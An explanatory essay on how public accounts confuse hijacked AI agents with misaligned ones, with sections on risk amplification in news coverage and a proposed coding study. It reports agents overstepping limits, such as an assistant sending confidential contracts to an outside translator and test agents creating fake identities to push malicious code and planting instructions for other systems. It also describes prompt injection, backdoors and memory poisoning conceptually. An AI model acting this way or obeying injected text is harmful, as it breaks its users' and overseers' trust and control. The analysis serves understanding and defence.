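# How public accounts confuse hijacked AI with misaligned AI

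## What separates a hijacked AI system from a misaligned one

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code, using websites or sending messages. According to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, an agent consists of at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools, and organisations can run it with little or no human oversight. When an agent does harm, people outside usually see the harm long before they learn the cause, if they ever do. An attacker may have taken over the agent, a user may have ordered the harm, or the agent may have pursued its task in a way nobody wanted. News reports often call all of these "rogue AI". Conflation means treating a hijacked or misused system as one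 with harmful goals of its own, or the reverse, and it can lead people to blame the wrong party and fix the wrong problem.

### One leak, four causes

Suppose an AI office assistant with access to a company's mail and documents sends a folder of confidential contracts to a stranger. The mail log shows one message sent from the assistant's account. At least four different sequences of events could have led to this.

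In one case, the stranger had earlier emailed the company and hidden an instruction in the message. The assistant read the email during its normal work and obeyed the hidden text as though its user had typed it. This is prompt injection, a form of hijacking, or compromise, in which an outsider gains control of an AI system against the wishes of its developer or user. The stranger intended the harm. The same trick could work in any office whose assistant can both read outside mail and send files, so the fix is to separate those two abilities.

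Another possibility is that an employee was selling the contracts and told the assistant to send them. That would be misuse, in which a person with ordinary access directs an AI system to do harm. Whether it happens again elsewhere depends mostly on people. The company can respond as it would to any dishonest insider, by withdrawing the employee's access and watching for unusual exports.

In another version, nobody wanted the contracts to leave the company. A manager asked the assistant to get them translated by Friday. The company's translation tool was down, so the assistant found a freelance translator online and sent the whole folder. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals, or chooses means, that its developer and user did not want, with no attacker steering it. Here the assistant pursued a harmless goal by unwanted means. Every copy of the same model might do the same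 when the permitted method is unavailable, so the main repair is up to the developer, who has to change the model's training and then test it on tasks that recreate this situation.

Finally, the company may have meant the assistant to see only its public price lists, but an administrator may have given it access to the whole drive by mistake. When a member of the public asked about prices, the assistant attached every matching document, including contracts. Engineers would call this a containment failure, which means that the limits intended to keep a system inside a test or a task do not hold, whatever the system was trying to do. The failure will recur wherever administrators have copied the same settings, and it will stop when they correct them.

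| What lay behind the leak | Term | Who intended the harm | Where it would recur | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email | Prompt injection (hijacking) | The outside attacker | Similar assistants that read outside mail and can send files | Take away the power to send files while the assistant handles outside text |
| A malicious employee | Misuse | The employee | Wherever someone with access has a motive | Withdraw access, monitor exports |
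| A route the assistant chose to finish its task | Misalignment | Nobody | Potentially every copy of the model facing a similar obstacle | Change the training, test again |
| Permissions set too widely | Containment failure | Nobody | Offices with the same settings | Correct the settings |

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in all four histories. NIST lists "least privilege", giving a system only the access its task requires, among the ordinary security practices that organisations already apply to agents. A company can tighten permissions on the day of the leak, before it knows the cause, but this would not remove the dishonest employee or the model's inclination to improvise. Wide permissions can also accompany any of the other three causes, so "the limits failed" is a true but incomplete explanation of many incidents.

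### Who acted, and why

Attribution means judging who acted and why. These questions require different evidence, so investigators can answer the first while the second remains open. If an office's AI assistant emails out files, for example, investigators can confirm from the mail log within minutes that the assistant sent them, but not whether it was obeying a stranger or an employee, or acting on its own.

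The victim of an AI agent's actions can find it hard even to establish who acted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to the way the evidence is split. The victim sees what the agent does but cannot see which company's model it runs on or whose account pays for it. The company that hosts the model has detailed records for each account but cannot see what the agent did outside its own systems, so it has no quick way to find the right session. "Who acted" can therefore mean the agent, the person or firm that deployed it, or an outsider who hijacked it, and an investigator may be able to identify only one of them.

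*Deviant Machines*, by the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), examines incidents from 2026 in which AI agents departed from their rules. For each, it separately rates confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions and confidence in the stated reason. Of the sixteen entries in its evidence table, thirteen have a plain "high" for the actor, but only one has a "high" for the cause. That entry concerns pricing agents in an economic experiment, where researchers could vary the conditions and compare the results. In the best-known case, the July 2026 break-in at the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, the actor is known but the motive is contested. The sample cannot show how common such incidents are, because it contains only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed. It also excludes misuse directed by people.

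It is much harder to establish why an AI system acted than which system acted. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but experiments have found that such explanations can be unfaithful to what drove the behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat that text as an account the system produced, not as a report of its motive. Their example is the AI developer Anthropic, whose models had reached real computer systems during security exercises. In July 2026 the company attributed the incidents mostly to faulty test arrangements, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was itself biased, though nobody had changed their mind about which models acted.

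### Cases that belong to two categories

The hidden instruction in the office example works because the language model inside the assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an outsider slips commands to a database through a web form. Software engineers fixed the cause of that problem by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data. A language model has no equivalent separation between data and commands. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and a sentence in an email is as much a part of that text as the user's request.

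Developers can defend against hijacking by training a model to give trusted instructions more weight, or by marking outside text so that the model can more easily tell it apart. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and remedies, such measures reduce the risk without removing it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out new designs that enforce a separation, or limits placed outside the model. David C would put most of the effort into outside limits, so that when a system reads text from some party, its powers drop to those the party ought to have. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, could then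 do only what the stranger should be allowed to do.

A successful prompt injection is an attack that also exposes a weakness in the model. An attacker caused these particular contracts to be sent out on this particular day, but the attempt succeeded because of that weakness. Identifying the attacker does not clear the developer or the company that let the assistant send files.

The weakness that lets an attacker hijack an AI could itself count as misalignment on a broad definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against people's intentions, values or norms, and an assistant that takes orders from strangers arguably fits. The narrower definition, which requires that no attacker is steering the AI, has the advantage of providing a practical test. If the attacker is removed, the hijacked assistant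 goes back to sorting the mail, while the assistant that hired a translator is liable to do it again because no attacker was involved.

The test breaks down if the attacker secretly interfered with the system's development, which Bengio and colleagues call tampering. An attacker who tampers with training might plant a backdoor, a trigger that sets off particular behaviour, or a hidden objective that guides the model. An assistant corrupted in this way would keep leaking files after the attacker had lost interest, and so would its copies. Its behaviour is misaligned, but it is also compromised because an attacker caused that behaviour. The repair has to address both the model and the attacker's access, since replacing the model achieves little if the attacker can still reach the next one's training. The seriousness of the danger is disputed. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple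 hidden objectives, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had established whether tampering is feasible in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it.

An attacker can also hijack an agent without changing the model, by corrupting its stored memory, the notes and documents it consults from one session to the next. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied an existing method for diagnosing agent failures to 64 cases in which corrupted memory had caused the harm. The method misclassified all 64 as model misalignment. An organisation that acted on that diagnosis would retrain a sound model and leave the planted material in place, where it could cause the same failure again. The result does not estimate how often ordinary investigations go wrong, because it comes from one method and the researchers designed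 the attacks to look like legitimate documents. But it shows that a diagnostic method, as well as journalists, can confuse hijacking with misalignment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they work, describes a related mistake in which operators blame a user's instruction when the decisive input came from untrusted data returned by a tool.

In the last mixed case, the attacker is itself a misaligned agent. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 security tests in which agents had access to the open internet. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents in ten of the runs took nineteen unauthorised actions. One agent created several fake identities to persuade a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. Others planted instructions for other automated systems. If an AI office assistant had obeyed one of those instructions,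 its owner would have found what looked like an ordinary prompt injection, although no human attacker was involved. The tests also show how several causes can combine. The institute had deliberately switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and some of its prompts contained errors. Those errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct prompts acted in the same way.

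### How expert classifications treat the causes

Researchers who classify AI risks mostly keep these causes apart. The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled from other people's frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). The March 2026 version held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Where the description allowed, the team recorded which entity caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions. The other 21% involved interactions between the two or were unclear (the shares are rounded). Intentional and unintentional causes each accounted for 35%. These figures count the risks experts have written down, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

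In this scheme, a risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if an AI system is the one pursuing it. The leak by the assistant that sent contracts to a translator could therefore count as intentional, since sending them was part of the assistant's plan, even though no person wanted the leak. A second scheme in the repository sorts risks by type of harm, with separate headings for attacks on AI systems, malicious use, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either a human or an AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from the two together.

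Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, sort AI risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use across society. They warn that these categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", as hijacking illustrates. They discuss attacks on AI systems in a box in the cyberattack section, under malicious use, and misalignment under malfunctions. They also distinguish AI that undermines human control because somebody designed or instructed it to from AI that does so because it is misaligned.

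NIST's notice draws the sharpest distinction. It separates attacks that reach a model through hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and "uncompromised models" whose behaviour is still a threat, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives. It sets aside the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which is misuse. Chocron and colleagues put hijacked, misconfigured and misaligned agents into a single group, because in each case the operator meant no harm. That grouping suits their purpose of finding the operator, but it would be a poor guide for someone choosing a repair.

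### The meanings of "rogue AI"

Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, for giving different things the same name or the same thing different names. "Rogue AI" is a clear case of one name for different things. The press uses the term to mean AI acting outside its limits, and writers apply it to hijacked, misused and misaligned systems alike.

Security companies have done the same. In a 2024 series of articles, Trend Micro defined rogue AI as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity, and divided it into malicious, accidental and subverted kinds. Subverted systems are hijacked ones, while malicious systems are those that attackers build or run themselves. Accidental cases range from an internal help chatbot that reveals colleagues' salaries to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Trend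 Micro also described deliberate attacks as a type of misalignment, which removes the distinction. But the company had to restore the distinction to give advice. It recommended close monitoring of resources for accidental cases, protection of data and networks for malicious ones, and controls on authorisation and content for subverted ones.

The term's meaning has remained unsettled. OWASP (2025), an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, included "Rogue Agents" in a top ten for AI agents and described the entry in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The same list has a separate entry for hijacking of an agent's goals. But the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a summary by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious agents", which again includes hijacked ones.

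Specialists also disagree about whether "rogue" fits particular events. In Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?*, a 2026 news article about that year's incidents, the computer scientist Aanjhan Ranganathan said that AI "hasn't gone rogue" because it was not being malicious, and blamed human errors such as badly configured test environments. The security expert Bruce Schneier would allow the word but prefers "genial genie", meaning one that grants a wish in a ruinous way. Anthony Aguirre, who heads a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological threats, stressed that the systems had left their test environments and done things that would be felonies for a human. Much of the disagreement is about what "rogue" means, since Ranganathan takes it to imply malice, while Schneier can accept it for a system that goes wrong while pursuing what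 someone asked for.

The same article contains a small conflation of its own. Ranganathan attributes the trouble partly to the difficulty of separating data from instructions, using the example of an email that carries a contrary order. This explains prompt injection, but the article doesn't mention an outsider planting an instruction in any of the incidents it recounts. A reader could conclude that better protection against hostile emails would have prevented those incidents, although nothing in the article supports that. The word "rogue" alone is even less helpful, because what a reader can infer from it about the cause depends on how often writers use it for each kind of incident.

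## How news coverage makes AI incidents seem larger or smaller

To find out how much the word "rogue" reveals about an incident, someone would have to count how often journalists use it for hijacked systems and how often for misaligned ones. Researchers have analysed a great deal of AI news, but usually to learn why some hazards alarm the public much more, or much less, than experts expect. Many start with the social amplification of risk, the process by which media, institutions and conversation make a hazard seem larger or smaller than its direct harm would suggest. Confusing hijacked AI with misaligned AI is a mistake about the kind of danger rather than its size, but it is probably connected to amplification, because the cause people assign to an accident affects how much it worries them.

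### From an event to its ripples

The framework comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which dealt mainly with nuclear power and chemical pollution. Its leading example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues thought the escaped radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's operator, led to stricter regulation and turned more people against nuclear power. They used the word "attenuation" for cases where the public pays little attention to a serious hazard, such as smoking, indoor radon or driving without a seat belt.

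The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a discovery of pollution or a report of someone's exposure. Few people witness it. Everyone else learns of it through signals, meaning any information about the hazard that reaches them. Those signals pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification "stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the organisation that manages it, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and a person's own friends and colleagues. People at each station select part of what they receive, interpret it and send on a new message, so they can change a signal both when they receive it and when they pass it on.

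A message can carry facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols. In the case of the office assistant that sent confidential contracts to a stranger, an engineer reports the fact that the assistant's account sent a folder to an outside address. A manager finds no request for this in the user's chat, infers that the assistant acted on its own, and tells a trade journalist so. The journalist adds the value judgement that customers deserve better, and an editor adds a symbol by putting "rogue AI" in the headline. If the real cause was an instruction hidden in an email, the manager's inference was wrong and the headline made the error memorable, although nobody lied. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful single way to amplify or weaken a message.

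"The Social Amplification of Risk: A Conceptual Framework" (1988) lists four features of information that can raise alarm. The first is volume, whatever the content, partly because reassuring statements may not cancel out frightening ones. The second is drama. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania. The third is the symbolic associations of particular words, such as "dump" for a waste site. The fourth is dispute, since public argument among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. When computer scientists argue in the press over whether an AI system has "gone rogue", the argument may therefore alarm people whichever side is right.

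Distortion can begin before journalists are involved. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, the public was intensely concerned about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although its staff knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Later audiences therefore heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air. Information about an AI incident often comes first from the company that built or ran the system, and later accounts depend heavily on what the company chooses to investigate and disclose.

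In the second stage, people and institutions respond. They use mental shortcuts to judge the danger, and political groups may take up the issue and harden their positions. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it. The effects then spread from the victims to the company responsible, then to its whole industry and perhaps to other technologies. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a Swiss cheese. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

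The reaction to an incident can even increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation. Similarly, a company might respond to one AI hijacking by banning AI office assistants, and some employees would then use personal accounts that the company cannot monitor.

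### Signal value, and why "the AI chose this" should alarm people more

A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because the public regards railways as familiar and well understood. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped develop the framework, explained such differences by an event's signal value. An event has high signal value if people take it as a sign that a hazard is new, or more serious than they had thought. They then judge the event less by the harm it did than by the harm they expect to follow.

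Kasperson and colleagues matched several kinds of events with the messages people might draw from them. News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous site suggests that the managers have lost control. If officials resign on principle, people may conclude that somebody is hiding the danger. A scientific dispute about a health study suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard. Regulators who try to reassure the public by saying that a contaminant is a very small risk compared with others may seem not to care about the people it will harm.

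This framework is much older than AI agents, but it leads to a prediction about AI. Suppose two newspapers report the same leak of contracts. One says that someone exploited a known hole in the assistant's defences, and the other says that the AI chose to send the files. The harm is identical, so any difference in readers' alarm has to come from what they infer.

| Possible inference | "Someone exploited a known hole" | "The AI chose this" |
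|---|---|---|
| Experts do not understand the hazard | Weak, since burglary and hacking are familiar | Strong, since the behaviour seems to have surprised its makers |
| Nobody can control it | Weak, if readers assume that a known hole has a known repair | Strong, since there is no intruder to shut out |
| The people in charge are incompetent | Strong, since they knew about the hole | Moderate, depending on whether they had any warning |
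| Worse is likely to follow | Mainly for others with the same hole | For anyone who uses the same model, and perhaps any AI |

The second explanation should worry people more on three of the four inferences, the exception being incompetence. A company that ignored a known security flaw looks careless, and readers may well be angrier with it than with a company whose system surprised everyone. The prediction is therefore about fear of the technology, not anger at a company, which belongs with the experiments on blame.

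The prediction also depends on whether readers assume a "hole" can be fixed. Developers have no complete fix for prompt injection, as David C's comparison with SQL injection shows, so a full explanation of a hijacking could be nearly as unsettling as a story about misalignment. Signal value should also fade with repetition. If agents regularly departed from their instructions in minor and well-understood ways, stories about this might come to have as little signal value as stories about train crashes.

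Whether "the AI chose this" makes sense to readers depends on what they think an AI system is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI with interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They looked for frames, the patterns of selection and wording through which people decide what a problem is and who caused it. One of the three main debates they found was about the "mind" of an AI system, with views ranging from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike "digital mind". They also found that people used frames to manage four difficulties, including assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will look for the person using it, but someone who thinks of it as a mind can hold the AI responsible without looking further.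 Anthis and colleagues also cite Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier warning that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for the autonomy of the humans behind them.

If the prediction is right, a report that mistakes a hijacking for the AI's own choice would alarm more people than the opposite mistake, and so would probably spread further. A later correction that blamed a hacker would be less alarming and might reach fewer readers. There is some indirect evidence that alarming accounts spread further. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) describes a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that put more emphasis on AI as a threat to society had more views and comments. However, that study did not compare accounts that gave different causes for an incident. A direct test would give people accounts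 of a leak that differ only in the sentence about its cause, then ask how likely they think a worse incident is.

### Whether the framework predicts anything

Critics have long complained that the framework describes public reactions after the fact without predicting them. Whether coverage of an incident is heavy or light, a researcher can find a station that amplified or damped it. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left its predictive power to "the test of time". An early test was the project behind *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The project set out to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification, but concluded that the framework could not capture the complexity of risk issues in the UK.

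In a well-known defence, *The logical structure of the social amplification of risk framework (SARF)* (2010), a chapter in a book that Kasperson and Slovic helped to edit, calls the framework the most comprehensive tool available for studying risk. This does not really answer the objection, because the framework may be comprehensive and fail to predict for the same reason, which is that it has room for every outcome. Experiments are a better reply. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe work by Moussaïd and colleagues, who had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain and measured how it changed. The message became more alarming as people passed it on, so at least one part of the process can be observed under controlled conditions.

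Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, tried to address a related complaint, that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened. Most earlier studies had tracked the rise in news stories about a single topic, such as swine flu, which can make any topic look important because there is nothing to compare it with. Bryce and colleagues instead collected 271,854 US news articles from 2000 to 2021 using general words for risk, such as "harm" and "uncertainty", and sorted them into seven broad categories. They then identified 14 events that stood out from the ordinary level of risk news in their category. They also found that COVID-19 coverage coincided with a drop in other risk news, so a hazard can get less coverage because another is getting more. An AI incident reported in a quiet week may look more important than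 an identical one reported during a war, and studies that search only for AI stories cannot correct for this.

The other main objection is to the word "amplification" itself. A sound engineer can compare an amplifier's output with its input, but it is unclear what the input would be for a risk. According to a paper from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, the sociologist Arie Rip asked whether people who speak of amplification are describing an objective miscalculation or making a value judgement. If they are making a value judgement, saying that the media amplified a risk may mean little more than that other people worry about it more than the speaker does.

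Kasperson and colleagues anticipated this point, denying that there is any "true" risk that society then distorts. They argued that public alarm can correct technical estimates that leave out real harms, such as lost confidence in institutions. But they began by asking why risks that experts assess as "relatively minor" cause such concern, so in practice they still used expert opinion as the baseline. That works for some hazards, but much less well for misaligned AI, because experts disagree widely about how much danger to expect from it.

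It is easier to check whether a news story confuses hijacked AI with misaligned AI than whether it exaggerates or understates an incident. Whether somebody hid an instruction in an email is a question of fact, even if investigators cannot always answer it. A newspaper that calls a hijacked assistant misaligned is wrong however dangerous AI is, so a study of this confusion would not need to settle how dangerous AI is. It would still need a good record of what caused each incident, which is often missing.

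### Severe incidents and noticed incidents

*Resonant Risk* (Khan, 2026) illustrates that an incident can get much more or less public attention than its technical harm would suggest. Khan rated six cyber and AI incidents for technical severity and for "resonance", roughly the strength of the public reaction, taking into account media visibility, spread on social media, loss of trust and the response from institutions.

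| Incident | Technical severity | Resonance |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax breach (2017), personal data of about 147 million people | High | High |
| SolarWinds (2020), attackers entered US agencies through a software update | Very high | Moderate |
| Colonial Pipeline (2021), ransomware led to fuel shortages | High | Very high |
| Fraud using a cloned voice of a company executive | Moderate | High |
| Court filings with case citations invented by ChatGPT (2023) | Low to moderate | High |
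| Fabricated screenshots of AI output (2024) | Low | Moderate to high |

All three AI cases are rated higher for resonance than for severity, while SolarWinds has the highest severity and the lowest resonance. Khan says the reaction to SolarWinds was muted because the incident was technically complex, was discovered late and had no immediate effect on ordinary consumers. A hijacked AI agent could easily fit that description. The public might hardly notice if it copied files undetected for months through a complicated flaw.

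The Colonial Pipeline attack complicates the prediction about signal value. Criminals used ransomware, a familiar kind of attack, yet the incident has the highest resonance of the six because drivers on the US East Coast could not buy fuel. An AI incident with effects on that scale would presumably get enormous attention whatever caused it. The cause is likely to matter more for the many incidents whose direct harm is small or invisible, because readers have little else to judge them by.

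Khan rated both the severity and the resonance of each case, based on a personal interpretation of published accounts. The selection also favours the theory, because Khan included only cases that had attracted measurable attention and produced visible consequences. The six cases therefore cannot show how often serious incidents go unreported. None of them involves an AI agent that someone hijacked or that departed from its instructions. Research by Dias and Mendonça on the Equifax and Capital One breaches, which Khan summarises, gives the general pattern some independent support. They found that perceived risk rose with the volume of coverage, but also depended on how much dread the breach inspired and how much people distrusted the company.

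### Whether readers take over the media's concerns

Press amplification matters less if readers ignore it. Kim and Jung studied this in South Korea, where most people read news through internet portals. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI from Naver, the largest portal, published by 115 outlets between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 reader comments, taking up to ten of the most-liked under each article. They split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences, discarded very short comments, and used a language model to group each set of texts into topics.

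Most of the prominent topics had little to do with danger. The largest topic in the articles was business adoption of AI, and others were about robots, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and share prices. The largest topic in readers' comments was short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall. The grouping was also rather rough. For example, a comment that likened ChatGPT to the *Terminator* films was placed in a topic labelled "cryptocurrencies and damages".

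To find out which risks each side stressed, Kim and Jung took definitions of 22 AI risks from earlier research and compared them with the topics. They turned each definition and each topic into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A is the vector for a risk and B is the vector for a topic. The top of the fraction grows as the two vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths, so texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Kim and Jung treated scores of 0.5 or more as meaningful.

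In the articles, the best match was with cybersecurity, at 0.576. In the comments, the best match was with misuse, at 0.507, just ahead of disruption to industries at 0.506, and cybersecurity was not among the top five. "Cybersecurity" covered unauthorised access to an AI system and manipulation of it, so it is the study's closest category to hijacking. "Misuse" mostly meant plagiarism and cheating, which are very different from an employee ordering an AI to steal. The closest category to misalignment was "governance", which included problems of human control over AI behaviour and scored 0.510 in the articles and 0.492 in the comments.

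Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified some risks but had limited influence on what readers discussed. This gives some reason to doubt that the public simply absorbs the press's explanation of whether an AI was hijacked or misaligned, but the evidence is not strong. Many of the differences between similarity scores are small, and the scores measure how closely a text resembles a definition, not how large the writer thinks the risk is. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification. The comments they studied also came from people reacting to particular news stories, who may differ from the public at large.

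For *Where Risk Travels* (2026), Yao and Xi surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Users who perceived more hallucination also tended to think the media were hyping the subject, and those who perceived more hype saw greater risk and were more willing to share information about it. Yao and Xi found no direct link for the corresponding route through dissatisfaction with government, except when they accounted for how much control people felt they had over their own behaviour.

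In Yao and Xi's sample, people who suspected hype tended to see more danger, contrary to what one might expect. More worryingly, neither route was associated with a greater tendency to check information. If the same holds for stories about hijacked or misaligned agents, alarmed readers would pass on a mistaken cause without verifying it. But Yao and Xi measured what people thought of the coverage, not the coverage itself. They also report associations, which don't show whether perceived hype raises fear or frightened people notice more hype. And they studied hallucinations, which occur in ordinary use and involve no attacker and no agent taking actions.

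### What the coverage is about

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, come closest to counting the causes that matter here. They gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that mentioned an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. The model then assigned each effect to one of seven broad categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, compiled by Slattery and colleagues. On 300 effects the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's average accuracy score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed cases, was 0.90 out of 1.

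The most common category was social, economic and environmental harm, which appeared in 36% of articles from the six countries combined. An article could appear in several categories. Three other categories are relevant to the causes of an AI incident.

| Category | What it includes | Share of all articles | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda carried out with AI | 33% | 31% (US) to 39% (Australia) |
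| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals, but also unreliable or opaque systems | 19% | 14% (Australia) to 21% (Israel) |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems, but also leaks of personal data | 15% | 14% (US) to 19% (Israel) |

Articles about people using AI to do harm were therefore more than twice as common as those about privacy and security, where a hijacked AI would belong. That gives a rough idea of what readers hear about most, but not the share of stories about hijacking or misalignment, because each falls in a category that also covers other risks. The repository separates the two under narrower headings. Allaham and colleagues showed the model those headings but published results only for the seven broad categories. A researcher with their data could probably produce the missing figures by classifying the effects again.

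Even then, the figures would measure what journalists wrote about, not whether they were right. The model classified a one-sentence summary of each effect. If an article wrongly said that an AI had acted on its own, the summary would repeat the mistake and the effect would count as a safety failure. Some of the finer headings also combine causes. The dangerous capabilities heading, for example, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunction.

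Among US outlets, those on the right mentioned misuse most often, in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for those on the left. Within the safety category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, including ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones concentrated on dangerous capabilities, human extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Users usually break guardrails deliberately, whereas loss of control suggests a machine acting against everyone's wishes. Readers of the two kinds of outlet could therefore both have read about "AI safety" but have quite different causes in mind.

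Because of paywalls and missing pages, the researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified. The figures for Israel and South Africa come from just 266 and 206 articles, respectively. The sample ends in October 2024, before the 2026 agent incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined.

### Why a rising count can mislead

Counts of AI incidents have themselves become news. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the number of reported incidents at 92 a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. The 2025 figure is about three and a half times the 2022 figure, but that does not necessarily mean AI became three and a half times as dangerous.

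Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why the conclusion does not follow. A database of incidents cannot measure risk unless one also knows how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents anyone reports. In simplified form:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share that someone reports

If the use of AI doubled between two years and each incident became 75% more likely to be reported, the number of reported incidents would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.75, or 3.5, even though each use was as safe as before. These numbers are illustrative, because the actual figures for use and reporting are unknown. The number of reported incidents could also level off while the danger increased, if journalists lost interest in minor AI failures.

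Among the incidents that someone reports, news coverage can make some kinds seem more common than they are. The OECD's monitor uses news coverage as a source, and the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, relies heavily on newspaper articles. An incident with high signal value is more likely to be covered and therefore recorded. If journalists prefer stories in which the AI seems to have acted on its own, such incidents will be over-represented, and a researcher who later consults the database may conclude that they are common. Policymakers may then cite the total, journalists may report what the policymakers said, and editors may become more willing to run the next AI story.

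Abraham and colleagues use driverless cars as a case study because companies must report incidents by law, which makes it possible to calculate a rate per distance travelled. AI agents have no equivalent measure yet. Incidents per million tasks might work if developers published the number of tasks, and a separate rate for each cause would make the measure more useful.

### How a study could measure conflation

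None of the content studies described here reports hijacking separately from misalignment, though other researchers may have done so. Even the large study by Allaham and colleagues lacks separate figures, which suggests that nobody designing these studies has treated the distinction as important, although the coding needed to measure it is not complicated.

One group of coders would read only the news stories, coding the headline and the article separately because many people see just the headline. They would note who or what is the subject of the main verb, which cause the writer gives (hijacking, misuse, misalignment, containment failure, several of these or none), and whether the writer states the cause as fact, attributes it to somebody or expresses doubt. They would also mark words that imply a choice or a goal, such as "decided", "lied" or "tried to". A second group, who would not see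 the news stories, would establish the cause from technical reports, using the same options plus "not established".

The researchers would then compare the two, counting a story as conflation only if its stated cause contradicts the record. A story that gives no cause is incomplete, and one that states a cause as fact when nobody had established it is overconfident. Both could mislead readers, but neither is the same as calling a hijacked system misaligned. The comparison should use what was known when the story appeared, because companies revise their explanations, as Anthropic did in 2026. Two people should code each item independently to show how far the results depend on personal judgement.

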